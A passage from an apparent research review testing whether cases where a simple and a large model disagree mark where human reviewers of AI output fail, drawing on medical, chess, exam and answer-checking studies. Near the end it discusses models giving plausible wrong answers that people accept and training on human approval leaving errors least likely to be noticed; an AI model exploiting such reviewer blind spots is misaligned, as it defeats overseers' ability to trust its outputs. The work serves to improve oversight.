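To find out why doctors made these errors, Mullainathan and Obermeyer fitted a series of linear models to the test results, each using a different number of variables. On the held-out visits, the model with 224 variables best predicted the test results, while the model with 49 best predicted whom doctors chose to test.

The heart-attack study used doctors' decisions to set the size of its transparent model, which can help such a model resemble the people it stands in for. The model's weights, however, come from the test results. Its choice of variables is also somewhat arbitrary, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out, because many of them carry overlapping information. The model still has 49 weights, more than anyone could keep in mind.

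The researchers then subtracted the 49-variable model's prediction for each patient from the 224-variable model's to get the patient's "extra risk." They found that extra risk predicted test results but not doctors' choices, as it should if doctors' thinking resembles the smaller model.

| | Effect on whether doctors test | Effect on whether a test leads to treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the 49-variable model | 1.358 | 1.319 |
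| Extra risk in the 224-variable model | −0.005 (standard error 0.033) | 1.099 (standard error 0.236) |

When a patient's simple risk, as predicted by the 49-variable model, was ten percentage points higher, a doctor was almost 14 points more likely to order a test. Ten points of extra risk made practically no difference to testing, but among tested patients they went with an 11-point higher chance of treatment. The estimated effect of extra risk on testing is fairly precise. Even at the top of its 95 per cent confidence interval, it would be less than a twentieth of the effect of simple risk.

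This is the most direct support for assumption 2 so far. Where the smaller model underestimated a patient's risk, doctors did not, on average, correct for this. However, Mullainathan and Obermeyer appear to have chosen the two model sizes using the same held-out visits they used for the table, which favours this result. They found a similar pattern with decision trees and in insurance records from across the US, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

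The result also covers only the variables in the data. A doctor who ignores dozens of weak predictors in the records may be responding in subtle ways to a patient's face or voice. The 49-variable model explains 11 per cent of the variation in whom doctors tested, so plenty of other things affected their choices.

Doctors also made some errors that the simple model does not make. Chest pain is one of the model's 49 variables, with a weight that reflects how often it accompanies a blockage, but doctors gave it much more weight. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors overreact to symptoms that stand out or fit the stereotype of a heart attack. A supervisor who looked for reviewers' mistakes only where there is a gap between the simple and large models would miss errors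 like these.

Each additional year since a doctor's training was associated with a 0.58 percentage point higher chance of testing the highest-risk patients and a slightly lower chance of testing the lowest-risk ones. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a single transparent model will describe some doctors better than others.

### How much follows from the definitions

Mullainathan and Obermeyer also asked how many of the doctors' errors an overly simple view of risk might explain. For each patient, they compared the simple risk, predicted by the 49-variable model, with the full risk, predicted by the large model with 16,405 variables. They divided patients into fifths by the difference between the two. Of the under-tested patients, 74.2 per cent were in the fifth whose simple risk was furthest below their full risk. Of the over-tested patients, 35.5 per cent were in the opposite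 fifth.

The 20 per cent that an even spread would give is not a fair baseline for these shares. The under-tested are by definition patients with a high full risk and no test, and a high full risk makes it more likely that simple risk falls well short of it. Some of the 74.2 per cent would therefore be there whatever the doctors did.

This effect can be large even when doctors' judgment plays no part. Suppose the two risk scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8 and doctors decide whom to test by tossing a coin. About 42 per cent of the untested patients in the top 5 per cent for full risk would still be in the fifth of patients whose simple risk is furthest below their full risk.

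Another result in the study looks like an extreme case of the same thing. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated the comparison with a risk score built from just nine symptoms typical of a heart attack, 99.4 per cent of the under-tested were in the bottom fifth. A score based on nine yes-or-no answers can hardly give anyone a very high risk, so nearly every patient with a high full risk will end up there. The researchers mention the score's narrow range as a reason for caution.

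A better benchmark would be patients with equally high full risk whom doctors did test. If far fewer than 74.2 per cent of them were in the same fifth, the difference would reflect something about the doctors' choices. The analysis of extra risk is the cleaner evidence because it doesn't sort patients by full risk before looking at what doctors did.

### Too simple or too complex?

The conclusion that doctors use too simple a model contradicts an older view. Mullainathan and Obermeyer attribute the older view to the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl, who compared clinical judgement with statistical prediction in 1989. In that view, people use too complex a model, and a statistical formula does better because it is simpler. If so, people would often go wrong by departing from a simple rule that was right, and their errors would occur in cases the transparent model gets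 right. Mullainathan and Obermeyer think their result may differ because modern statistical tools are better at fitting complicated natural phenomena.

Psychologists have a way to measure whether people's departures from a simple model do any good. In the *lens model*, which goes back to Egon Brunswik, a person judges something uncertain from several cues, such as a job candidate's likely success from test scores and references. Researchers fit one linear model that predicts the outcome from the cues and another that predicts the person's judgements from the same cues. The accuracy of the judgements then splits into two parts:

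r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

Here r is the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes. Rₑ measures how well one linear model predicts the outcomes, and Rₛ measures how well a second linear model predicts the person's judgements. G is the correlation between the two models' predictions, and C is the correlation between their residuals. C is positive when the judgements tend to depart from their model in the same direction as the outcomes depart from theirs.

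C bears directly on assumption 2. A linear model with a few cues is transparent, and C shows whether people get anything right that the model misses. If people fail wherever the model fails, C should be close to zero.

Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) gathered results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers. (The published version, from 2008, has 249 tasks.) The averages were 0.81 for G, 0.79 for Rₑ, 0.80 for Rₛ and 0.05 for C. At these values, the linear part of the equation contributes 0.51 to accuracy and the part with C contributes 0.02, though it would contribute 0.37 if C were 1. Judges also matched the outcomes less well when there were more than three cues (G was 0.71, compared with 0.88 for two or three), as one would expect if people can weigh only a few considerations at once.

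However, the average C is probably an underestimate, so it does not settle the question. Most of the tasks were laboratory experiments, and many papers did not report C. Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero in those cases, which they consider reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the data. If an experimenter produces the outcomes from a linear formula plus random noise, a judge has nothing to find beyond the linear model.

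Other groups of tasks had higher values. C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. It averaged 0.13 when judges had to work out the cues themselves and 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth think the judges who worked out their own cues were using information the researchers had left out of their models. So a positive C does not always mean that someone is reasoning in a more complex way. An expert may have seen something that isn't in the table, such as a patient's ECG.

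Measurement errors can also distort these figures. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticises earlier reviews for not correcting for them properly. Noise in the outcomes has a similar effect because no judge can predict it, so it weakens the correlation between the residuals. A team with a good large model could reduce this problem by replacing the recorded outcomes with the model's predictions, as Agrawal and colleagues did for the Moral Machine.

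The averages also suggest how both sides of the dispute could be right. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated that replacing each judge with a perfectly consistent linear model of that judge would raise the average correlation with the outcomes from 0.55 to 0.64, although they had no new cases on which to test this. People's judgements may therefore follow a simple pattern, as the heart-attack study suggests, plus a lot of unhelpful variation that makes them look more complex than a formula. A gap region might help to locate the errors that come from the simple pattern, but it would not locate the random ones, since those can occur on any of the cases being judged.

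### Shallow and deep search in chess

A chess engine is a program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions, usually in units worth one pawn. The best engines are now far stronger than any person, so their scores are a good but imperfect guide to which moves are mistakes.

Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used a chess engine to estimate how difficult positions are for people. Guid describes the procedure in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving* (2010). The engine first searches two half-moves ahead (one move by each player), then three, and so on up to twelve. Whenever its best move changes, the procedure adds the difference in score between the new best move and the second-best. Suppose the engine ranks a knight move first until depth 5, when a rook move overtakes it by 0.4 pawns, and then a bishop move takes the lead by 0.2 pawns at depth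 9. The difficulty is then 0.6. If the same move ranks first at every depth, the difficulty is zero.

This resembles the proposal's comparison of two models, with a shallow search in place of the transparent model and a deep search in place of the large one. It assumes that people, like a shallow search, tend to favor moves that look good until one calculates further.

Guid and Bratko applied the measure to World Championship games by 14 champions. The champions made few errors in positions with low difficulty scores, and their errors grew as the scores rose. The scores also matched chess experts' descriptions of playing styles, with José Raúl Capablanca mostly facing simple positions and Mikhail Tal facing many complicated ones. Guid then estimated how much each champion would lose per move, measured in pawns, if he had faced the same mix of positions as Capablanca or Tal.

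| Champion | With Capablanca's mix | With Tal's mix |
|---|---|---|
| Kramnik | 0.099 | 0.109 |
| Capablanca | 0.101 | 0.118 |
| Kasparov | 0.124 | 0.133 |
| Tal | 0.140 | 0.149 |
| Steinitz | 0.211 | 0.228 |

All five would do worse with Tal's positions, though the differences between players are much larger than the difference between the two mixes.

Part of the link between difficulty and errors is built into the method, because the same engine supplied both the difficulty scores and the errors. A position also gets a high score only if one move is clearly better than the next best at some search depth, and in such positions a wrong move is likely to be a serious error. The engine, Crafty, was weaker than many of the champions, but this matters less because Guid and Bratko got much the same ranking of the players with stronger engines in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating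 Human Skill at Chess*. They say that adjusting for the difficulty of positions needs more work.

A shallow search is also a doubtful substitute for a human player. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), a study of chess with shuffled starting positions, found that the largest advantages in a search to depth 10 were mostly products of the shallow depth. Similarly, when a deeper search changes the best move, it may in some cases be correcting an odd preference of the engine that no person would have shared. Engines with adjustable strength have a related problem. At lower settings, the engine Stockfish searches less deeply and adds a random bias to its choice of move. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) notes that the resulting errors differ from human ones.

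*Otter* (2026) describes a model trained to imitate human chess players and reports that it predicts too few blunders. Training makes the model favour the most common human move, which is usually a sensible one. The paper says that all earlier models of human chess share this limitation. A team that used one of these models to predict reviewers' mistakes could therefore underestimate how often people make serious errors.

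Guid warns against using his measure for a single position. It is meant for averages over large sets. A supervisor using a similar measure could compare groups of cases but not decide whether a particular case needs a second reviewer.

### Blunders in solved endgames

Moves near the end of a game can be judged without an engine. Computers have worked backwards from finished games to build a *tablebase*, which lists whether each position with six or fewer pieces is a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) defines a blunder as a move that worsens this result, such as one that turns a win into a draw. The paper uses 24.6 million decisions in these positions by amateurs on an internet server and 880,000 by the world's strongest players, leaving out positions that were already lost.

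Their main measure of difficulty is a position's *blunder potential*, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 20 moves are legal and 18 are blunders, the blunder potential is 0.9. A simple formula with one constant roughly matches how often people blunder when the blunder potential is β:

chance of a blunder = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The constant c is how many times more likely a player is to pick any given safe move than any given blunder. The best fit was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. At a blunder potential of 0.5, the formula gives blunder rates of about 6 per cent for the amateurs and 1 per cent for the top players. At 0.9, the rates are about 38 and 8 per cent.

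Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict blunders by amateurs in a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Time the player had left | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential only | 73% |
| All measures of the position | 75% |
| Position, ratings and time together | 75% |

When Anderson and colleagues predicted single moves, knowing the position was far more useful than knowing who was playing. Raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased the blunder rate by more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points did, a gap at which the stronger player wins almost every game. This is compatible with the table of champions, in which the players differed more than the mixes of positions, because each mix averages over many positions.

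Blunder potential is also the failure rate of someone who picks moves at random. Random choice is about as transparent as a method can be, and the tablebase is never wrong, so blunder potential is the chance that a position will be a gap case between the two. People tended to fail where random choice fails, which supports assumption 2. But random choice uses no chess knowledge, and a position full of losing moves is dangerous for almost anyone, so the result is little evidence of whether people would also fail in the same places as a transparent model that used some chess knowledge.

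In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Anderson and colleagues have no explanation for these "skill-anomalous" positions. Perhaps the stronger players were following a rule of thumb that usually works. When the researchers compared blunders and good moves in the same position, players' ratings became more useful, predicting which was which 62 per cent of the time.

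An online quiz also tested whether people know where others go wrong. The 720 participants saw pairs of chess endgames, along with the players' ratings and remaining time, and guessed in which one White had blundered. They were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the statistical model. Someone deciding where to send reviewers may therefore do better with a measure of difficulty than with intuition, at least in a domain where a good measure exists.

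### Difficulty for different players

*Variation entropy* is a newer measure that takes account of a player's skill. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, starts from the sequence of best moves that an engine recommends. At each step, let Δ be the difference in score between the best and second-best moves, in hundredths of a pawn. Considering only these two moves, the chance that a player finds the best one is

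p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ₀ is the smallest difference that the player can reliably notice. Barthelemy sets it to 100 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. The entropy of the sequence is the sum of −log₂ p over all its steps, so a step adds one bit if the two moves are equally good and almost nothing if the best move is obvious. For eight half-moves with a difference of 20 at each step, the total is 6.9 bits for a beginner and 1.5 for an expert. Barthelemy treats 4 bits as roughly the most that people can manage comfortably.

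Barthelemy calculated this entropy for about 9,500 positions from 100 games at a world rapid chess championship. High entropy was concentrated in nearly equal positions for experts, but was common across almost the whole range of positions for beginners and intermediate players. About 64 per cent of positions had scores within one pawn of equality, and Barthelemy concludes that an engine's evaluation of these is often of limited use to non-experts.

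However, no beginners played in those games. The "beginner" results come from changing Δ₀ in the formula, and the study did not compare entropy with mistakes by players at any level. The measure also treats a small difference between the best two moves as a sign of difficulty, whereas Guid's procedure adds little in that case, on the grounds that choosing between equally good moves isn't hard. Barthelemy's measure rates how hard it is to find the exact best move, even when missing it would make little difference. A supervisor would presumably care more about serious mistakes.

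Results from games confirm that an engine's score leaves out part of what makes a position hard for people. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) examined 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish scores as equal to within a tenth of a pawn. After Park adjusted for players' ratings, some of these positions consistently favoured White and others Black, typically by about two percentage points of White's score. The pattern reappeared in games by a separate group of accounts, and players on the disadvantaged side took longer over their moves. Players choose their own openings, so Park does not claim that the positions themselves cause the difference.

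### Making a decision and checking one

In these studies, the emergency doctors decided whom to test and the chess players chose their own moves. None of them had to accept or reject a model's answer. The records therefore show where people fail to solve a problem, but not how often they catch a model's errors.

The doctors had only two options, so checking a recommendation would be much like making the decision themselves. But a recommendation can also change what a doctor thinks about. Many of the high-risk patients had not had an ECG, so their doctors apparently never suspected a heart problem. A message suggesting a test might have made them look again. A mistaken "low risk" rating could discourage a doctor who did suspect a problem.

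A chess player has to choose among perhaps 20 or 30 moves, while a checker can look for a reply that defeats one proposed move. Anderson and colleagues have some indirect evidence on how much this difference matters. In positions with only one safe move, players blundered more often when the mistake would have been hard for the opponent to punish. A checker would probably struggle with those positions too, because exposing a blunder means finding the reply that punishes it. In positions with only one bad move, the relationship was reversed, and the researchers could not explain why.

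Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest showing the model's predictions to doctors during the visit. A hospital that did this could record which predictions doctors overruled and what happened to the patients. It could then compare how often doctors rejected wrong predictions when the 49-variable model and the large model agreed and when the two models differed.

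## Do people and models find the same cases hard?

Emergency doctors seem to judge heart-attack risk with something like a simple model. Test questions make it easier to study whether other people do the same on other tasks, because researchers can give the same questions to people and to models. Assumption 2 predicts that people will do worse on the questions a transparent model gets wrong. But very few of these studies include a transparent model, so most of the evidence is about weaker and stronger language models.

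### Estimating difficulty from who gets it right

The share of people who get a question right is a poor measure of its difficulty if different people answered different questions. *Item response theory*, which exam designers use, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model,

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

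A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73 per cent if their ability is one point above the difficulty, and to 88 per cent if it is two points above. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of who answered which questions correctly. A question that only the most able test-takers get right therefore gets a high difficulty score.

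The test-takers can also be models. Using a single Rasch scale for both people and models means assuming that every test-taker finds the same questions hard. Because that assumption is in doubt here, researchers estimate difficulty separately for people and for models, then compare the two sets of estimates.

### Twenty-one models as a class of students

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave four exams to 21 language models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5. They used the models' answers to estimate each question's Rasch difficulty, then measured how well these estimates correlated with difficulties from real students, including more than 300 medical students per question for the medical exam. A correlation of 1 would mean that the questions have the same order of difficulty for both groups, and 0 that the two orders are unrelated.

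| Exam | Correlation | Questions that 90% of models solve | The same, for the hardest third for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing (US college admission) | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

The figure of 70.4 per cent is for medicine only, where questions that students found hard were only slightly harder for the models. The results imply that nearly all the models solved about 78 per cent of the easier questions and 70 per cent of the third that students found hardest. In mathematics the difference was much larger, roughly 66 against 32 per cent.

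The low correlation in medicine is partly a ceiling effect. When every model answers every question, the Rasch model gives the same difficulty to all questions with the same number of right answers. Three-quarters of the medical questions were answered correctly by 19, 20 or 21 models, so they share just three difficulty values. This leaves little variation to correlate with how hard the questions are for students.

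The ceiling is still a problem for the proposal. Even the smallest Llama 2 model got 71 per cent of the medical questions right, though only 23 per cent of the SAT mathematics questions. A team that compared a weak language model with a strong one would find only a small gap on many of the medical questions that students find hardest, so it would not send reviewers to those questions.

The reverse mismatch was rare. At most 1.3 per cent of the questions in the easiest third for people were answered incorrectly by more than half of the models.

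A supervisor could ask a model which questions people find hard. Li and colleagues tested this by showing models each question with its correct answer. GPT-4.1's estimates had the highest average correlation with students' difficulties, at 0.44, while GPT-5's correlation was 0.34. Telling the models to answer like a weak student typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

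### Difficulty measures that don't use people's scores

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used a far larger class of language models, with between 4,354 and 5,870 tested on each of six datasets. It compared how hard each question was for the models with measures such as school grade, expert ratings, answer length and the number of reasoning steps required. Most of the correlations were weak or close to zero.

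The exceptions did not hold across datasets. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but at −0.08 in MATH, a set of competition problems. Answer length correlated with difficulty at 0.56 in MATH but at −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that models and people find different things hard. That may be true, but none of these measures records how people performed. A question's grade level mostly reflects when schools teach the topic, and the measures do not consistently agree with one another. The exam results are better evidence because real students took the exams.

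### Broad types and single items

The closest match between people and models comes from *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of how people and models find the best explanation for some facts. Across 160 items, the share of models that solved an item correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did. People were right 85 per cent of the time on items that at least three-quarters of the models solved. On items that at least three-quarters of the models failed, people were right 49 per cent of the time, which is about what guessing would give. If most tasks were like this, models' failures would predict people's failures well.

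People and models often find different cases hard. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four models on spotting synthetic images in the context of legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation between people's successes and any one model's was only 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that people who classify distorted images share more errors with each other than with almost any model. If models mostly fail on the same cases as other models, comparing two of them may miss cases that only people find hard.

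A gap region is a group of inputs, though, so it might be enough for people and models to find the same groups hard. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) gave six tasks to children and to models that can read images. Tasks that were harder for the children tended to be harder for the models too, but the correlations within each task were small. For example, flat shapes were easier than solid ones for the children to rotate mentally, but harder for the models. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) found that six types of sentence that initially mislead readers had a similar order of difficulty for models and people. A broad description of a gap region may therefore transfer from models to people better than a fine one, although six groups are very few to base this on.

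### HumanVQA

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled the conditions for people much more carefully. They took 960 questions about images from ten existing benchmarks and reduced each to two possible answers. In the main online study, 100 participants answered 240 questions each. They saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before the image or only afterwards. They were right 67 per cent of the time when they saw the image briefly and read the question afterwards, and 81 per cent of the time when they read the question first and had unlimited viewing time.

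Kang and colleagues compared 20 models with the majority answer under this easiest condition. Each model solved between 32 and 71 items that the majority of people missed. For the eleven strongest models that read the image and question together, 76 per cent of these items came from V*, MME-RealWorld and RealWorldQA, which together make up only 30 per cent of the test. V* and MME-RealWorld involve small details in large images.

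People agreed with one another 70 per cent of the time on these items, compared with 88 per cent on items that both they and the models got right. A typical item had about six answers, and if six people guess between two options and do not tie, the more common answer gets 73 per cent of their votes on average. So on many of these items people may have been guessing rather than sharing a misconception.

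This is probably because participants couldn't see the detail. The images were between 2.5 and 6.7 inches wide, and participants could not zoom in. On V*, they were right 61 per cent of the time even in the easiest condition, whereas the original V* paper reported human accuracy of 99 per cent. The two tests differed in other ways too, but a reviewer with a bigger screen might find many of these items easy.

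### Do the weaker models miss the same items?

Six of the 20 models process the image before they receive the question, and they were only 57 to 64 per cent accurate. If they failed on the cases that people got wrong and the strong models got right, this would be close to a direct test of assumption 2.

Kang and colleagues do not report this overlap, but their figures allow an estimate for one of the six, SigLIP. It missed 389 of the 960 items, and on about 386 items exactly one of SigLIP and the majority of people was wrong. Both totals include the items that only SigLIP missed, so the number that both missed must be about equal to the number that only people missed. SigLIP therefore missed about half of the items that people missed, compared with 41 per cent of all items. The link is in the direction that the proposal needs, but it is weak.

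Two of the benchmarks show why the gap between weak and strong models is a poor guide to where people need help. Kang and colleagues also tested the models on items from V*, MME-RealWorld, RealWorldQA and WhatsUp with all the original answer options. The six weak models averaged 24 per cent, about the same as guessing, while the best models reached around 80 per cent, so all four benchmarks would look like gap regions. People also struggled with V*. But on WhatsUp, which tests spatial relations between objects, most people in the easiest condition got all 96 two-option items right. A supervisor who relied on the gap would send reviewers to both benchmarks, but the reviewers would need extra help only with V*.

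It is also doubtful that weaker models are better at predicting what people find hard. In the studies of children and of misleading sentences, larger models tended to match people's difficulties more closely than smaller ones. *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. For sentences with quantifiers such as "all" and "some", the difficulties estimated from transformers correlated with people's at 0.61, compared with 0.03 for LSTMs. The LSTMs did better on some other categories, including world knowledge.

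Some evidence points the other way. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) estimated how much of the evidence behind a model's answers people also use, and found more overlap for a smaller model than for a larger one. The overlap was substantial in mathematics and essentially absent in moral reasoning. The paper treats these as rough patterns because it had to use an average over many people instead of each person's own evidence.

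### Knowledge, perception, attention and time

Models have read far more than any person, which probably explains much of the difference on the medical exam. Knowledge also matters with photographs. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that the best human labeller on ImageNet was right on 99.0 per cent of images of objects but 95.4 per cent of images of plants, animals and other organisms, while models' accuracy differed less between the two groups. Naming an organism requires specialist knowledge more often than naming an object does, as with the crabs in the pruning study.

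Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, measured this kind of difference with a version of item response theory that has five skills instead of one. They used trivia answers from 155 people and about 70 computer systems. For each question, the method estimates how much each skill matters and how difficult the question is on that skill. A question can then be hard for someone weak in one skill but easy for someone else with the same overall ability.

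Large models did best on questions about historical events, where they could draw on stored facts. People did best on indirect clues, such as a description of a fictional character that avoids names and key phrases. Programs that search Wikipedia for matching text did not improve on these questions when they retrieved more pages. The simplest of those programs only match words, so they are nearly transparent, and they were weak on the questions people handled best. The language models in this study are old, and current ones may handle indirect clues much better.

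People can also get a question wrong because their attention lapses. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) had people and AI agents answer 500 questions from collections of documents. Their accuracy was similar, but the questions they got right overlapped little more than chance would predict. At least 70 per cent of the models solved 24 of the 86 questions that people failed. The paper attributes these failures to tiredness and to overlooking words like "not". A tired person can miss a "not" even in a very simple sentence, and a gap between two models would not predict that mistake.

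Some of these limits depend on working conditions. In HumanVQA, extra viewing time alone raised accuracy by about nine percentage points when people had not seen the question in advance. A supervisor can make a case easier for reviewers by giving them more time, a zoom function or a reference book, but this doesn't change the gap between the two models.

### Comparisons with a transparent model

*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) comes close to the comparison the proposal needs. The task was to tell human writing from text by GPT-2, an early language model. The paper tests a classifier that only counts words, a much stronger one based on BERT, and university students who had first gone through ten examples. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

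| How GPT-2 chose each word | Word counts | BERT | Gap (points) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the 40 likeliest words | 79% | 88% | 9 | 64% |
| From the likeliest words that together cover 96% of the probability | 60% | 81% | 21 | 77% |
| From all words | 59% | 79% | 20 | 71% |

People did worst where the gap between the simple and large models was smallest and the word-counting model did best. When GPT-2 chooses only from the 40 most likely next words, it uses common words too often. Readers don't notice this, but a program can detect it by counting words. The other two methods allow unlikely words, which produce the odd or contradictory statements that people quickly spot.

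This is the opposite of what assumption 2 predicts, but the human test covered only three types of text, with 50 machine-written passages of each. The word counter also has up to 50,000 weights, so it is transparent only in the sense that each prediction is a simple sum.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studies a rule that anyone can follow. Under this rule, one sentence implies another if it contains all of the other's words. The rule correctly accepts that "The lawyer was advised by the actor" implies "The actor advised the lawyer", but it also wrongly accepts that "The doctors visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctors". The paper introduces a test in which every pair of sentences satisfies the rule, but in half the pairs the first sentence does not imply the second.

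Crowd workers were right on 75 per cent of the cases the rule gets right and 77 per cent of those it gets wrong, so the latter were no harder for them. BERT initially failed on most of the cases the rule gets wrong, but did very well after training on similar examples, which would turn many of those cases into gap cases. A defender of the proposal could fairly object that this rule is a poor stand-in for people, because they do not read by matching words.

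An older and more favourable result comes from 1996. *Designing Statistical Language Learners* compared a simple statistical program with seven people at working out the structure of noun phrases, such as whether a "plastic water bottle" is a plastic bottle for water or a bottle for plastic water. Without context, the program was right 80.7 per cent of the time and the people 81.5 per cent on average. The program agreed with six of the seven people more often than the two least similar people agreed with each other. But agreement includes shared right answers as well as shared mistakes, and without a large model in the comparison, the gap cases can't be identified.

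*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018) provides data for a better test. Its "Challenge" set consists of science questions that two simple methods both got wrong, one based on text search and the other on which words tend to occur together. Researchers could select the questions that a current large model gets right from this set and from the paper's "Easy" set, then compare people's scores on the two groups.

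No published study seems to have given the same items to a transparent model, a large model and people, and reported which items each got wrong. Most comparisons use a weaker neural network in place of the transparent model, and the HumanVQA and exam results suggest such a network is a poor substitute.

People in these studies also answered the questions themselves, so the studies measure how hard questions are to solve, not how hard a model's answers are to check. This difference matters less for HumanVQA's two-option items than for an exam question with five options, where someone who can't pick the right answer may still know enough to reject a particular wrong one.

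## Experiments in which people check model answers

Assumption 3 is that cases that are hard to solve are also hard to check. Testing it requires experiments in which people see a model's answer and decide whether to accept it, which the people in HumanVQA did not do.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a reviewer checks every answer. The reviewer rejects 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones. The *catch rate*, the share of wrong answers that the reviewer rejects, is 60 per cent. The *false alarm rate*, the share of right answers rejected, is 10 per cent.

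Neither rate means much on its own. Someone who rejects every answer has a catch rate of 100 per cent, but also a false alarm rate of 100 per cent. Someone who rejects three answers in ten at random has a rate of about 30 per cent for both. A reviewer is telling right answers from wrong ones only if their catch rate is higher than their false alarm rate.

Overall accuracy can hide both. The reviewer above judges 84 answers correctly, while someone who approved everything unread would judge 80 correctly. If the model improved to 98 right answers and the reviewer's two rates stayed the same, approving everything would be correct for 98 answers, and the reviewer would be correct for about 89. Nearly nine in ten of the reviewer's rejections would then be mistaken.

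A test of the proposal needs to measure how often reviewers reject wrong answers and how often they reject correct ones, both inside and outside a gap region. If a supervisor warns reviewers about a region, they may reject more of all the answers there, and so catch more errors without judging any better.

### Easy and hard questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared how well people check answers at different levels of difficulty. The 32 language models they studied, including GPT-4, were released between 2020 and 2023, so the results describe mistakes made by an earlier generation of models.

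The researchers used five kinds of task and put them all on one scale from 0 to 100, which estimates the percentage of ordinary people who would fail. The estimates are based on participants' expectations, not their performance.

| Task | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Anagram | "efe" | 18 |
| Addition | 24,427 + 7,120 | 35 |
| Science | What happens when light shines through a diamond (four options) | 37 |
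| Changing a text | Shorten each keynote in an agenda by 15 minutes | 55 |
| Geography | The largest city within 98 km of Altea | 93 |
| Anagram | "elmtweoascnednkg" | 97 |

In a separate survey, participants marked models' outputs as correct, incorrect or not an answer, or said that they were unsure. They typically accepted between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*. They therefore caught at most 60 to 90 per cent of the wrong answers, and fewer if "unsure" doesn't count as a rejection.

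Zhou and colleagues looked for a safe range of easy questions, where models rarely made mistakes and people rarely accepted those mistakes. They found one for easy additions and a wider one for anagrams, but none for the other three tasks, even among the easiest questions. This result combines the models' error rate with the rate at which participants caught errors, and the proposal has to keep these two rates separate. Still, the result is a reason not to leave easy cases unreviewed.

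The anagrams are hard to solve but easy to check. Few people could unscramble the last one in the table, but anyone can confirm "acknowledgements" by ticking off the letters. To check the answer about the city near Altea, however, a person without a map has to know the geography. How closely the difficulty of checking an answer follows the difficulty of finding it therefore depends on the task, as the factoring and Sudoku examples suggested.

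Participants could recognise the hard questions, and models made more mistakes on them, but Zhou and colleagues found that participants did not reject answers to these questions more often than answers to easier ones. Most participants were not experts, and specialists might have been more suspicious.

Early models often produced text that was not an answer, which is easy to spot, but later ones gave plausible wrong answers instead. This fits the argument by Bowkis and colleagues that training on human approval leaves the mistakes people are least likely to notice, although the study did not isolate that cause. Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* reports that newer models, including OpenAI's o1, still failed on questions people consider easy.

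### Planted errors

To measure catch rates, researchers can also plant mistakes. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) did this with 12 teaching videos and 12 people who had taught. These experts watched each video and scored it from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw a language model's scores, said how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the model's scores by at least two points. The experts knew that the model could be wrong, but not that any of its scores had been changed.

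The main comparison was between 26 planted errors and 80 scores that the model had got about right. The experts' agreement ratings had an AUC of 0.77, meaning they agreed less with a random planted error than with a random good score about 77 per cent of the time. The experts could therefore partly tell the two apart, but the AUC doesn't give the share of errors they caught, which would depend on how low a rating must be to count as a rejection.

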